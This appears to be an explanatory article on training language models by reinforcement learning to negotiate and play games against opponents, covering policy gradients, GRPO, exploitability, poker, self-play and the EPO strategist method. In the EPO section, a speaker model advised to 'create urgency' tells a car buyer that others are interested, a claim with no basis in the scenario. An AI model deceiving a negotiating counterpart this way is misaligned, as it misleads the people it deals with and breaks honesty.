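# Training language models to reason strategically by reinforcement learning against opponents

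## How a language model is trained to act against other agents

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions based on what other agents want, know and are likely to do, as chess players and diplomats do. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, and it first acquires its abilities by learning to predict text that people wrote. Since 2025, researchers have also trained such models to act strategically by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The models play board and card games, haggle over prices and divide goods with other agents whose goals differ from theirs. It remains unclear whether a model that starts to win has learned to reason about opponents or only to beat the ones it met in training.

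A price negotiation shows why the other agent matters. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to buy products from a second language model acting as the seller. The buyer's budget and the seller's cost are each hidden from the other side. In a sample turn, the buyer has a budget of 50 dollars and the seller asks for 40. The buyer could accept and pay 10 dollars less than its budget, but it counters with 35.

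Whether 35 is a good counter depends on a number the buyer cannot see. If the seller's cost is 30, the offer leaves both sides a profit. If the cost is 38, the seller cannot accept it, and a buyer who insists goes home with nothing. The reward in this experiment reflects the same dependence. For a deal at price $P$, with budget $B$ and seller's cost $C$, the buyer receives

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}.$$

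A deal at 40 dollars gives the buyer a reward of 0.5 against the seller whose cost is 30 and about 0.83 against the seller whose cost is 38. Ending without a deal gives 0. When the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, any deal brings a negative reward, so the buyer should walk away. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. The reward is verifiable, meaning that fixed rules compute it from the outcome, without a judge's opinion. The training program uses the seller's cost to compute the reward, but the buyer never sees that cost.

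### States, policies and games

The state is the situation in which an agent acts. For this buyer, it consists of the conversation so far, the budget, the list price and a description of the product. An action is a whole reply, made up of private reasoning that the seller does not see, a message, and a formal move such as an offer, an acceptance or an exit. The policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Here the policy is the language model, whose adjustable parameters $\theta$ determine the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ of giving reply $a$ in state $s$. The seller's answer to that reply produces the next state. The return is the total reward over an episode, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

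With one agent and fixed rules, this is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that other agents can appear in it only as part of the environment, with behaviour that never changes. A Markov game removes the restriction. It has $n$ players, the next state depends on the actions of all of them, and player $j$ has its own reward function $r^j$. The expected return of player $j$ is

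$$J^j(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r^j(s_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^n_t)\Big].$$

Player $j$'s score depends on everyone's policy, and $j$ controls only one of them. Every Markov decision process has a policy that no other policy can improve on, whatever the state. Many Markov games have none. In rock, paper, scissors, always playing paper is perfect against someone who always plays rock and hopeless against someone who always plays scissors. The policy that earns most against a given opponent is the best response to that opponent, and a new opponent may call for a new one. (Game theorists handle this with the idea of an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own policy.)

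Games also differ in how much the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so two opponents have nothing to gain by cooperating. In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors score lower than two cooperators. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, add that always cooperating doesn't solve the problem, because a selfish partner will exploit it. Bargaining over a price combines conflicting and shared interests. Once a deal is certain, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses, but if the talks fail, both lose the profit they could have shared.

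### From REINFORCE to GRPO

Most of the experiments use a policy gradient, a training method that makes actions more likely when they led to better results than expected. The model plays, the program scores the result, and a small change to the parameters raises or lowers the probability of the replies the model gave. The classic version is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for small neural networks. In current notation it estimates the direction of improvement as

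$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (G - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the chosen action more probable. The factor $G - b$ sets how far to move, and a negative value reverses the direction. Williams proved that, on average, updates of this form follow the gradient of expected reward, and that they do not require a model of how the environment produces the reward.

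The formula has no term for the opponent, who affects training only through the states and rewards the model receives. If predicting the seller helps the buyer earn more, the updates will favour replies based on good predictions. But the method doesn't require predictions, and a habit that happens to work on this seller becomes more likely in the same way.

The number $b$ is the baseline, an estimate of the expected return. If all the returns were positive and there were no baseline, every reply the model tried would become more probable in proportion to its return, and learning would be slow and noisy. Subtracting the baseline from the return gives the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates the advantage with a learned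 value function. PPO also clips the objective, so that changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in a single update brings no further gain.

For a language model the value function is expensive, since it is usually a second network about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method for training on mathematics, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times (64 times in that work), and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Attempt $i$ receives the advantage

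$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}.$$

Take four imagined negotiations over the same product, with a budget of 50 dollars and a seller's cost of 30:

| Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at 35 dollars | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| Deal at 40 dollars | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Deal at 45 dollars | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| No deal | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The deal at 45 saves the buyer money, but the update makes the replies that led to it less likely because the group's average result was better. Against a tougher seller, the average would be lower, and the same deal could have a positive advantage.

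### How a game differs from a maths problem

GRPO suits mathematics because a maths problem stays put. The model reads a question, writes one answer and receives one reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, note that this amounts to a contextual bandit, the simplest task in reinforcement learning: see a situation, choose once, collect the reward. A game takes many turns, and Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, separate two levels of decision in it. At the token level, each decision picks the next token, a word or a fragment of one. At the turn level, each decision is a complete reply $a_k$ to the state of the game $s_k$, after which the other player may act. The two levels connect through

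$$\pi(a_k \mid s_k) = \prod_{t} \pi(o_{k,t} \mid s_k, o_{k,<t}),$$

where $o_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of turn $k$. The probability of a move is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So training adjusts tokens, but the opponent responds to moves.

The reward also tends to come late. A buyer may open well, concede too much on the fourth turn and still close at a fair price. If the only reward comes at the end, plain GRPO gives every token in the conversation the same advantage, so the bad concession gets as much credit as the good opening. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. One remedy is to reward intermediate steps, which *DeepSeekMath* tried with mathematical reasoning. These process rewards help only if someone can tell mid-game which steps were good, and in a negotiation, whether a step was good again depends on the other side.

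GRPO's grouping is also harder to apply when a game has many turns. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, such as a maths question, but negotiations that start from the same prompt diverge after the first replies, and sampling a fresh group at every later turn would take too much compute. Piche and colleagues instead play several complete games from the same random starting conditions and compare each game's return from turn $t$ onwards with the average for the other games in the group at the same turn. This removes differences caused by the starting conditions, but the turns being compared may come from conversations that by then have little in common.

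The most important difference is that the opponent may be learning too. Williams assumed stationarity, meaning that the process generating rewards does not change over time. A maths problem satisfies this assumption because its answer stays the same throughout training, but a seller that also learns violates it. After meeting enough buyers who open low, the seller may start to open high, and advantages estimated from earlier games would then no longer be accurate for the buyer's current game.

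An experimenter can avoid this by freezing the opponent. Liu, Chen and colleagues froze the seller in their negotiation task, which formally makes it a single-agent problem again. But the buyer is then trained toward a best response to that particular seller, including its quirks. One such quirk is that a language model playing the seller sometimes agrees to sell below its own cost, so their program intercepts those replies before the buyer can profit from them. Subtler weaknesses, such as giving way to a certain phrase, would not be intercepted because they break no rule.

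A small experiment in Littman's 1994 paper suggests that a player's score against one opponent is weak evidence of how it will do against another. Littman trained players for simulated soccer on a four-by-five grid, one of them by a standard single-agent method against an opponent that moved at random. That player won 99.4% of its completed games against the random opponent and 26.1% against a hand-written one. He then froze the player and trained a challenger to beat it, and the frozen player won no games. Part of that collapse comes from the learning method, which produces players without randomness, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. Language models usually sample their replies, so they need not share that flaw. But Littman also attributed the difference between his players' results against the hand-written opponent largely to chance, and thought a slightly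 different opponent could have reversed it.

### What the experimenter chooses

Experiments with language models differ mainly in whom the model trains against, what earns the reward and which part of the system changes.

The opponent can be fixed, like the frozen seller. In self-play, the model plays against itself or earlier versions of itself, so the opponent improves as the model does. Piche and colleagues choose the opponent from a store of past versions with some probability and otherwise use the current version. They do this because a model trained only against its latest version can become good against recent versions but bad against older ones.

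The reward usually depends on the final result. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), for instance, a seller is rewarded with the share it captures of the gap between its private cost and the public list price, and it receives −1 for offering to sell at a loss. If each player instead receives the sum of both players' rewards, exploiting a partner helps only when it raises the total. Other designs reward a model for predicting what the opponent will do, or for how its moves affect the opponent's later behaviour.

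Some researchers, including Liu, Yu and colleagues, update all of a model's parameters during training. Piche and colleagues train only adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model, so storing many past opponents takes little space. A third option is to leave strategy to a separate component and use the language model to put that component's decisions into words.

Cicero, built at Meta for the board game Diplomacy, is the best-known system of that last kind. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and their promises are not binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to imitate messages from some 40,000 human games. A separate planner predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversations, then chose a move that did well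 against those predictions. The language model wrote messages to match the planner's intents, which were the moves it planned for Cicero and the moves it sought from the other player. Reinforcement learning shaped the planner's estimates of which positions and moves were good, but not the wording of the messages. The planner learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from how humans play, because an earlier agent trained by self-play alone did not share human conventions and had done poorly in games with several humans.

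In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its human opponents. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen more games with human players. They attributed Cicero's success to strategy and found that it remained weak at deception and persuasion. That fits its design, since Cicero evaluated its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and not for their effect on its relationships with other players. Later Diplomacy agents relied less on specialised parts; *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lists one that learned by self-play and another that needed only light fine-tuning. Since 2025, much of the work has trained the language model end to end, so that a single network interprets the situation, chooses an action and writes the messages. SPIRAL and MARSHAL do this in simple games, and *Learning to Sell*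 (2026) does it with a model of 30 billion parameters that sells several products to several buyers at once. End-to-end training makes it harder to observe opponent modelling, which means forming and using predictions about another player. Cicero made its predictions in a planner that its builders could inspect. A model trained end to end has no such component, and its written reasoning may not be what determines its moves, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether it predicts its opponents.

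## What game theory says about training against an opponent

Game theorists judge a policy by its payoffs against other policies, which doesn't require knowing how it works. Their measures therefore apply to a language model as well as to a lookup table. Researchers can also use them to describe exactly what is wrong with a policy that beats only the opponents it has played.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

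Write $J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$ for player $i$'s expected return, where $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. In this notation, the best response to those policies is

$$\mathrm{BR}^i(\pi^{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi^i} J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others. If $\pi_*$ denotes the equilibrium policies, then for every player $i$ and every alternative $\pi^i$,

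$$J^i(\pi^i_*, \pi^{-i}_*) \ge J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_*).$$

A two-player zero-sum game also has a value $v^i$, the return that player $i$ gets when both sides play an equilibrium. The exploitability of a policy is the gap between that value and the policy's worst case:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi^i) = v^i - \min_{\pi^{-i}} J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}).$$

In rock, paper, scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response. But if the opponent switches to scissors, the paper player loses 1 point every round. Training a best response to an opponent with an exploitability of only 0.25 has therefore produced a player with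 an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. That policy has an exploitability of 0 and earns 0 on average against everyone, including the opponent who overplays rock. A player can compromise by following the equilibrium in 80% of rounds and playing paper in the rest, which earns an average of 0.05 a round from that opponent and loses at most 0.2 a round on average against any other.

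Exploitability measures only a player's worst-case result. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, compares a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat with a program that always resigns. The two are equally exploitable, even though the first is clearly the better player.

### Kuhn poker

Several later experiments use Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards (a jack, a queen and a king). Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can check (decline to bet) or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second can call by matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot. If the first player checks, the second can also check, or can bet, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

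A jack cannot win a comparison of cards, so a bet with a jack is a bluff. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses the equilibrium probabilities below as a reference. The number $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 1/3, so the first player has infinitely many equilibrium policies.

| Card | First player opens with a bet | First player checks, then calls a bet | Second player bets after a check | Second player calls a bet |
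|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | $\alpha$ | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | $1/3 + \alpha$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | $3\alpha$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bluffing rates make the other player indifferent between calling and folding. Suppose the first player has the queen, checks and faces a bet. The second player always bets with a king and bets with a jack a third of the time, so the chance that the bet is a bluff is one in four. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip. If the second player bluffed more often, the first player should always call with the queen, and if the second player bluffed less often, the first player should always fold it. When both sides play an equilibrium, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, so the game's value to the first player is −1/18.

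A player can follow this table without knowing anything about the opponent. Equilibrium play doesn't require modelling the opponent during the game, so a model that holds up against every opponent isn't necessarily predicting what any of them will do.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play, which seems to avoid the trouble with a frozen opponent, works in some games but not others, according to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019). If the game is roughly transitive, so that a player who beats the current champion usually beats the former ones, self-play produces stronger and stronger players. In rock, paper, scissors, it goes in circles instead. An agent that favours rock leads its successor to favour paper, the next version favours scissors, and the one after that favours rock again.

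Learners that randomise can cycle too. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of rules by which each player favours the actions that would have earned most so far, with a penalty that keeps the player from committing abruptly to one. It proves that in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every action, almost every path of play keeps returning close to its starting point. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) notes that one well-known rule of this kind repeats its path exactly in rock, paper, scissors. The players' average behaviour over time still converges to equilibrium. Language-model training might fail to settle in the same way, but the proof doesn't establish that it will, because it covers idealised learners that adjust continuously.

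Since the average converges, one remedy is to train against it. In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. If the first policy is rock, the second is paper. Paper is still the best response to half rock and half paper. Scissors becomes the best response only when paper makes up more than two thirds of the history, and the swings in the average shrink as the history grows. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, described in the previous section, uses a store of past opponents for a similar reason.

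Fictitious play with neural networks takes a lot of computation, because finding each best response requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) made it practical by training one network with reinforcement learning to approximate best responses, while a second network learns to imitate the agent's average behaviour through supervised learning.

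An equal mixture of past policies is only one choice of opponent. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the idea as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The method keeps a growing set of policies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
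2. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is the choice of a whole policy, and compute a mixture of policies for each player.
3. Train a new policy against the opponent's mixture and add it to the set.

Fictitious play uses a uniform mixture, and ordinary self-play puts all the weight on the latest policy. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the mixtures converge to an equilibrium of the full game if each mixture is an exact equilibrium of the small game and each new policy is an exact best response. Deep learning only approximates these equilibria and best responses.

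Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents overfit to the partners they train with. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a grid, repeated the training changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. The pairs' combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. Training with a parallel version of PSRO reduced the drops to 5.5% and 15%. In a game of gathering apples, where the agents had little need to react to each other, swapping partners made almost no difference.

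Leagues go further by training some opponents specifically to find weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an agent for the video game StarCraft II, where even fictitious self-play did not produce strong players. Its league contained main agents, trained to beat all opponents, and exploiter agents, trained to expose the main agents' flaws. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

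These methods may be less necessary than researchers once thought. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play and PSRO failed to outperform well-tuned policy gradients such as PPO. One of the successful methods updates the policy by

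$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t),$$

where $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, such as uniform random play, and the third limits how far a single update can move. PPO has looser versions of both terms, and Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons gave it too weak a pull towards randomness. They tested only one original version of each rival method, on games that resemble one another, and they don't regard the question as settled. Still, the result is encouraging for language models, whose trainers mostly use relatives of PPO.

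### Safe play and profitable play

An equilibrium policy can win much less than a best response against a flawed opponent. Murgoci and colleagues calculated its winnings in Kuhn poker against several simple, flawed players. One never bluffs and folds every queen to a bet, and another bluffs with every jack and calls with every queen. Averaged over both seats, the equilibrium policy wins exactly 0 against either of them, because it makes its opponent indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing with a jack, and between calling and folding with a queen. A best response wins 0.25 chips per hand against each.

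Two projects from 2026 trained agents to collect such winnings without becoming easy to exploit. The agents are small neural networks built for poker, not language models. Both projects used Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds, with a shared card revealed between them. The game is small enough for a computer to calculate equilibria and best responses. Leduc results are given in big blinds (a standard betting unit) per hand.

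In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a four-layer network with two outputs, one that predicts the opponent's next action and one that chooses the agent's own. The action output learned to imitate a blend of the equilibrium and the best response to the current opponent. The weight on the equilibrium was 0.35 when the opponent played the equilibrium, and it fell to 0 for opponents with an exploitability of 0.40 or more. This imitation is supervised learning, unlike most of the training in the language-model experiments.

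Against twelve opponents held out from training, StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 more than the equilibrium policy did on the same deals. Most of that gain came from one reckless raiser, against whom it earned 0.821 more. The average gain against the other eleven was about 0.04. StratFormer did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium policy against an equilibrium opponent, and 0.171 worse against a player who called somewhat too often, apparently because it bluffed too much at someone who rarely folded. Caen and colleagues conclude that an agent must learn how to use its predictions about an opponent, as well as make them accurately.

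AlphaExploitem learned by reinforcement learning with PPO, playing against strong past versions of itself, a wider pool of older versions, and a set of weak hand-written players. One part of its network reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. To test what that record contributes, Murgoci and colleagues hid it from the trained agent. The last column of the table below averages their best-response figures for the individual opponents.

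| Game and weak opponents | AlphaExploitem | Same agent, earlier hands hidden | Equilibrium | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, met in training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, met in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

Hiding the earlier hands reduced the agent's winnings by at least half in every row. This is good evidence that the agent used information about the particular opponent, since nothing else about it changed. The evidence that this skill carries over to new opponents is more mixed. In Leduc the agent won slightly more against the new players, but they were weaker, and its share of possible winnings fell from about 72% to 60%. In Kuhn poker the share fell from over 90% to about half. Some of the new styles may be harder to detect, but part of what the agent learned was probably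 specific to the players it had met.

Both papers measure safety by how little the agent loses to an equilibrium player. This is a weak test, because in rock, paper, scissors a player who always plays paper also breaks even against the equilibrium, although no policy is more exploitable. A proper test needs an opponent that looks for the agent's weaknesses, and researchers have since run such tests on language models too.

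### Where the guarantee stops

The case for equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928:

$$\max_{\pi^1} \min_{\pi^2} J^1(\pi^1, \pi^2) = \min_{\pi^2} \max_{\pi^1} J^1(\pi^1, \pi^2) = v^1.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the highest return that player 1 can guarantee itself equals the lowest return to which player 2 can hold it. An equilibrium policy achieves this guarantee because, in equilibrium, player 2 is already maximising its own return and therefore minimising player 1's. If player 2 plays any other way, player 1 gets at least as much. So in a game like two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium policy and takes each seat half the time cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

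This reasoning fails when the players' interests partly coincide, because one side's gain is then not always the other's loss. An opponent who abandons the equilibrium may hurt both players. There may also be several equilibria with different payoffs, and a strategy from one may not work against a strategy from another. In the negotiation from the previous section, the buyer has a budget of 50 dollars and the seller has a cost of 30. Suppose each side privately fixes its limit in advance. A buyer who pays at most 35 and a seller who accepts no less than 35 are in equilibrium, and so are a buyer and a seller who both set their limits at 45. But if the buyer's limit is 35 and the seller's is 45, there is no deal and both get nothing. In social dilemmas, agents that each learn to maximise their own reward can also settle on mutual defection. Some researchers respond by training agents to influence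 how their partners learn.

Adding a third player removes the guarantee even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Schmid explains that any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who never acts and absorbs whatever the other two gain or lose. Three-player zero-sum games therefore include all the difficulties of two-player games with partly shared interests. An equilibrium also protects only against one player changing its policy at a time, and two opponents who change together can do more damage.

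Three-player Kuhn poker adds one card to the two-player game, and its full game tree has only 601 nodes, yet *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still uses it as a test problem for computing equilibria. The game has a known infinite family of equilibria, and in some of them the second player can shift winnings between the other two without leaving equilibrium. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that knowing the equilibria doesn't tell a player which one to use, because the result depends on what the others choose. A policy that models its opponents might do better, even against opponents who play an equilibrium.

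### What the theory leaves to experiment

Kuhn poker has two actions at each decision, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible 20-token replies. Nobody can list the policies in a game with that many replies or compute an exact best response to one. Researchers can train an attacker against the model, but the attacker may miss a weakness, so its winnings are only a lower bound on how exploitable the model is. The convergence results for fictitious play and PSRO assume best responses far more accurate than a few hundred updates to a language model are likely to produce.

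Language models also start with habits learned from human writing, which the theorems don't take into account. These habits can help. AlphaStar had up to $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and DeepMind thought the agent would have almost no chance of finding good strategies without first imitating human players. Imitation alone produced a policy better than 84% of active players. But a model's habits may also determine which strategies it tries and, in a bargaining game, which of many equilibria it expects. Two copies of the same model share those habits, so they may coordinate easily with each other but badly with anyone else.

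## Experiments that train a separate strategy model

Cicero used a planner to choose its moves and a language model to put them into words. *EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps that division but makes the planner a language model too. In its method, Explicit Policy Optimization (EPO), a strategist model writes a short piece of advice at each turn of a conversation, and a speaker model reads the advice and writes the message. Reinforcement learning trains the strategist while the speaker stays frozen.

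The two models are separate because training a model heavily on one task can make it worse at others. A frozen speaker keeps its general skills, and it can be a commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose parameters outsiders cannot access directly. In most of the experiments, the strategist was Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

### How the strategist learns

Let $G$ be the speaker's goal, $h_{1:t-1}$ the conversation before turn $t$, and $x_t$ the latest message from the other side. The strategist writes a strategy $a_t$, and the speaker then writes a message $y_t$:

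$$a_t = \mathrm{LLM}_s(G, h_{1:t-1}, a_{1:t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = \mathrm{LLM}_d(G, h_{1:t-1}, a_{1:t}, x_t).$$

The prompt limits each strategy to ten words, and the speaker doesn't have to follow the strategy. In one example, two characters bargain over a used BMW advertised at 5,000 dollars. The buyer's target is 4,600 dollars and the seller's is 3,260, and neither knows the other's target. Late in the negotiation, the seller's strategist advises creating urgency and offering a little flexibility. The speaker then tells the buyer that other people are interested in the car, a claim with no basis in the scenario, and offers it for 4,600 dollars.

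The strategist's training objective is the expected sum of its rewards, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\big]$, over a conversation of $T$ turns. The loss is a version of REINFORCE that averages over turns and over the $k_t$ tokens of each strategy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{A_t}{k_t}\, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is everything the strategist has read by turn $t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage of its strategy.

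GPT-4o assigns the rewards after each conversation ends. It receives the full text, the strategies, the goal and a score for how fully the character achieved the goal, and lists the strategies it rates as critical to that goal. Each listed strategy gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. These are process rewards, but GPT-4o assigns them with the conversation's outcome included in its input.

The advantage of each strategy is its discounted return divided by the largest return in the same conversation:

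$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{T-t} \gamma^i r_{t+i}, \qquad A_t = \frac{R_t}{\max(R_1, \dots, R_T)}.$$

Suppose a conversation has four turns, GPT-4o marks the second and fourth strategies as critical, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, as in the experiments.

| Turn | Reward | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.96 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Although the judge did not consider the strategy at turn 1 critical, it gets almost full credit, about twice as much as the critical strategy at turn 4. An opening can prepare a later success, so some credit for early turns makes sense, but the formula gives that credit whether or not the opening helped, and a discount of 0.99 barely reduces it over at most 20 turns.

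The advantages are also never negative. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the division as a kind of baseline, but subtracting an expected return would give a worse-than-expected strategy a negative advantage, and the division does not. A bad strategy becomes less likely only when its alternatives become more likely. The division also removes most of the difference between good and bad conversations. If GPT-4o labels even one strategy in a failed negotiation as critical, the highest advantage there is 1, the same as in a successful one.

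The first round of training uses conversations in which GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote both the strategies and the messages. Because the advantages are between 0 and 1, this round amounts to imitating GPT-4-Turbo, with more weight on some of its strategies than others. In later rounds the strategist learns from its own strategies through self-play. Two copies of it advise two GPT-4-Turbo speakers with different goals, GPT-4o marks the critical strategies, and the strategist trains on the results before the next round. Scores on the test scenarios rose with each round, though more slowly after the fifth.

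### Results on SOTOPIA

The main test was SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Two agents receive a scene, character profiles and private goals, and then talk. The scenes include negotiation, persuasion, collaboration and competition. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, rates each character on seven dimensions. Scores run from 0 to 10 for goal completion, believability and knowledge gained, from −5 to 5 for relationship and financial benefit, and from −10 to 0 for keeping secrets and following social rules. The full benchmark has 90 scenarios, and the 14 hardest form SOTOPIA-hard. EPO's training scenarios came from SOTOPIA-π, a collection that does not overlap with the benchmark.

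The table gives goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard. The same speaker model plays both characters.

| Strategist | GPT-4o as speaker | Llama3.1-70B as speaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 4.98 |
| Untrained Llama3-8B | 6.50 | 5.88 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 6.73 | 6.45 |
| Llama3-8B, supervised training | 6.76 | 6.96 |
| Llama3-8B, reinforcement learning | 7.20 | 7.07 |
| Llama3-8B, reinforcement learning and self-play | 7.78 | 7.48 |

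Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences, such as 6.73 against 6.76, mean little. The improvement from 6.27 to 7.78 is large, and Llama3.1-70B improved even more. But with GPT-4o as speaker, self-play raised the goal score by 0.58 while the average over all seven dimensions, including the goal score, stayed at 3.58. The other six scores must therefore have fallen by about 0.58 in total, which did not happen with Llama3.1-70B.

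Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. A strategist trained only on the final goal score reached 6.95, and adding the judge's process rewards raised this to 7.20. Self-play therefore added more than the process rewards did. The score was 7.03 when Mistral-7B replaced Llama3-8B and self-play was left out.

The evidence for separating the two models is weaker. With supervised training on SOTOPIA-hard, a single Llama3-8B that wrote both the strategy and the message scored 6.65. The separate strategist scored only 6.76, even though its speaker was GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

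The other two tests have no opponent. In WebShop, an agent buys a product that fits a description, and in ALFWorld it does household tasks in a text-based world. A single strategist learned from both. The table compares average reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, with that of ReAct, a method of prompting a model to reason before it acts.

| Task and acting model | ReAct | Supervised strategist | Strategist with reinforcement learning |
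|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GPT-4o | 61.9 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| WebShop, Llama3-8B | 58.2 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| ALFWorld, new task types, GPT-4o | 38.1 | 44.1 | 46.6 |
| ALFWorld, new task types, Llama3-8B | 3.0 | 10.5 | 14.2 |

Most of the gain came from supervised training. In ALFWorld, a single fine-tuned Llama3-8B did better than any of these pairs, scoring 60.4 on new task types, because GPT-4o played the game poorly even with advice. These results suggest that written advice can help an agent plan, but they cannot show whether the strategist reasons about opponents.

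### When only one side has the strategist

By default, EPO's strategist advises both characters, so the SOTOPIA scores measure how well the pair does together. In the BMW example, any price from $3,260 to $4,600 meets both the buyer's and the seller's targets. The characters settled at $4,750 with the supervised strategist, which missed the buyer's target. The final offer with the reinforcement-learning strategist was $4,600, which met both targets. A better joint score can therefore mean that the characters found a deal both could accept, without either outplaying the other.

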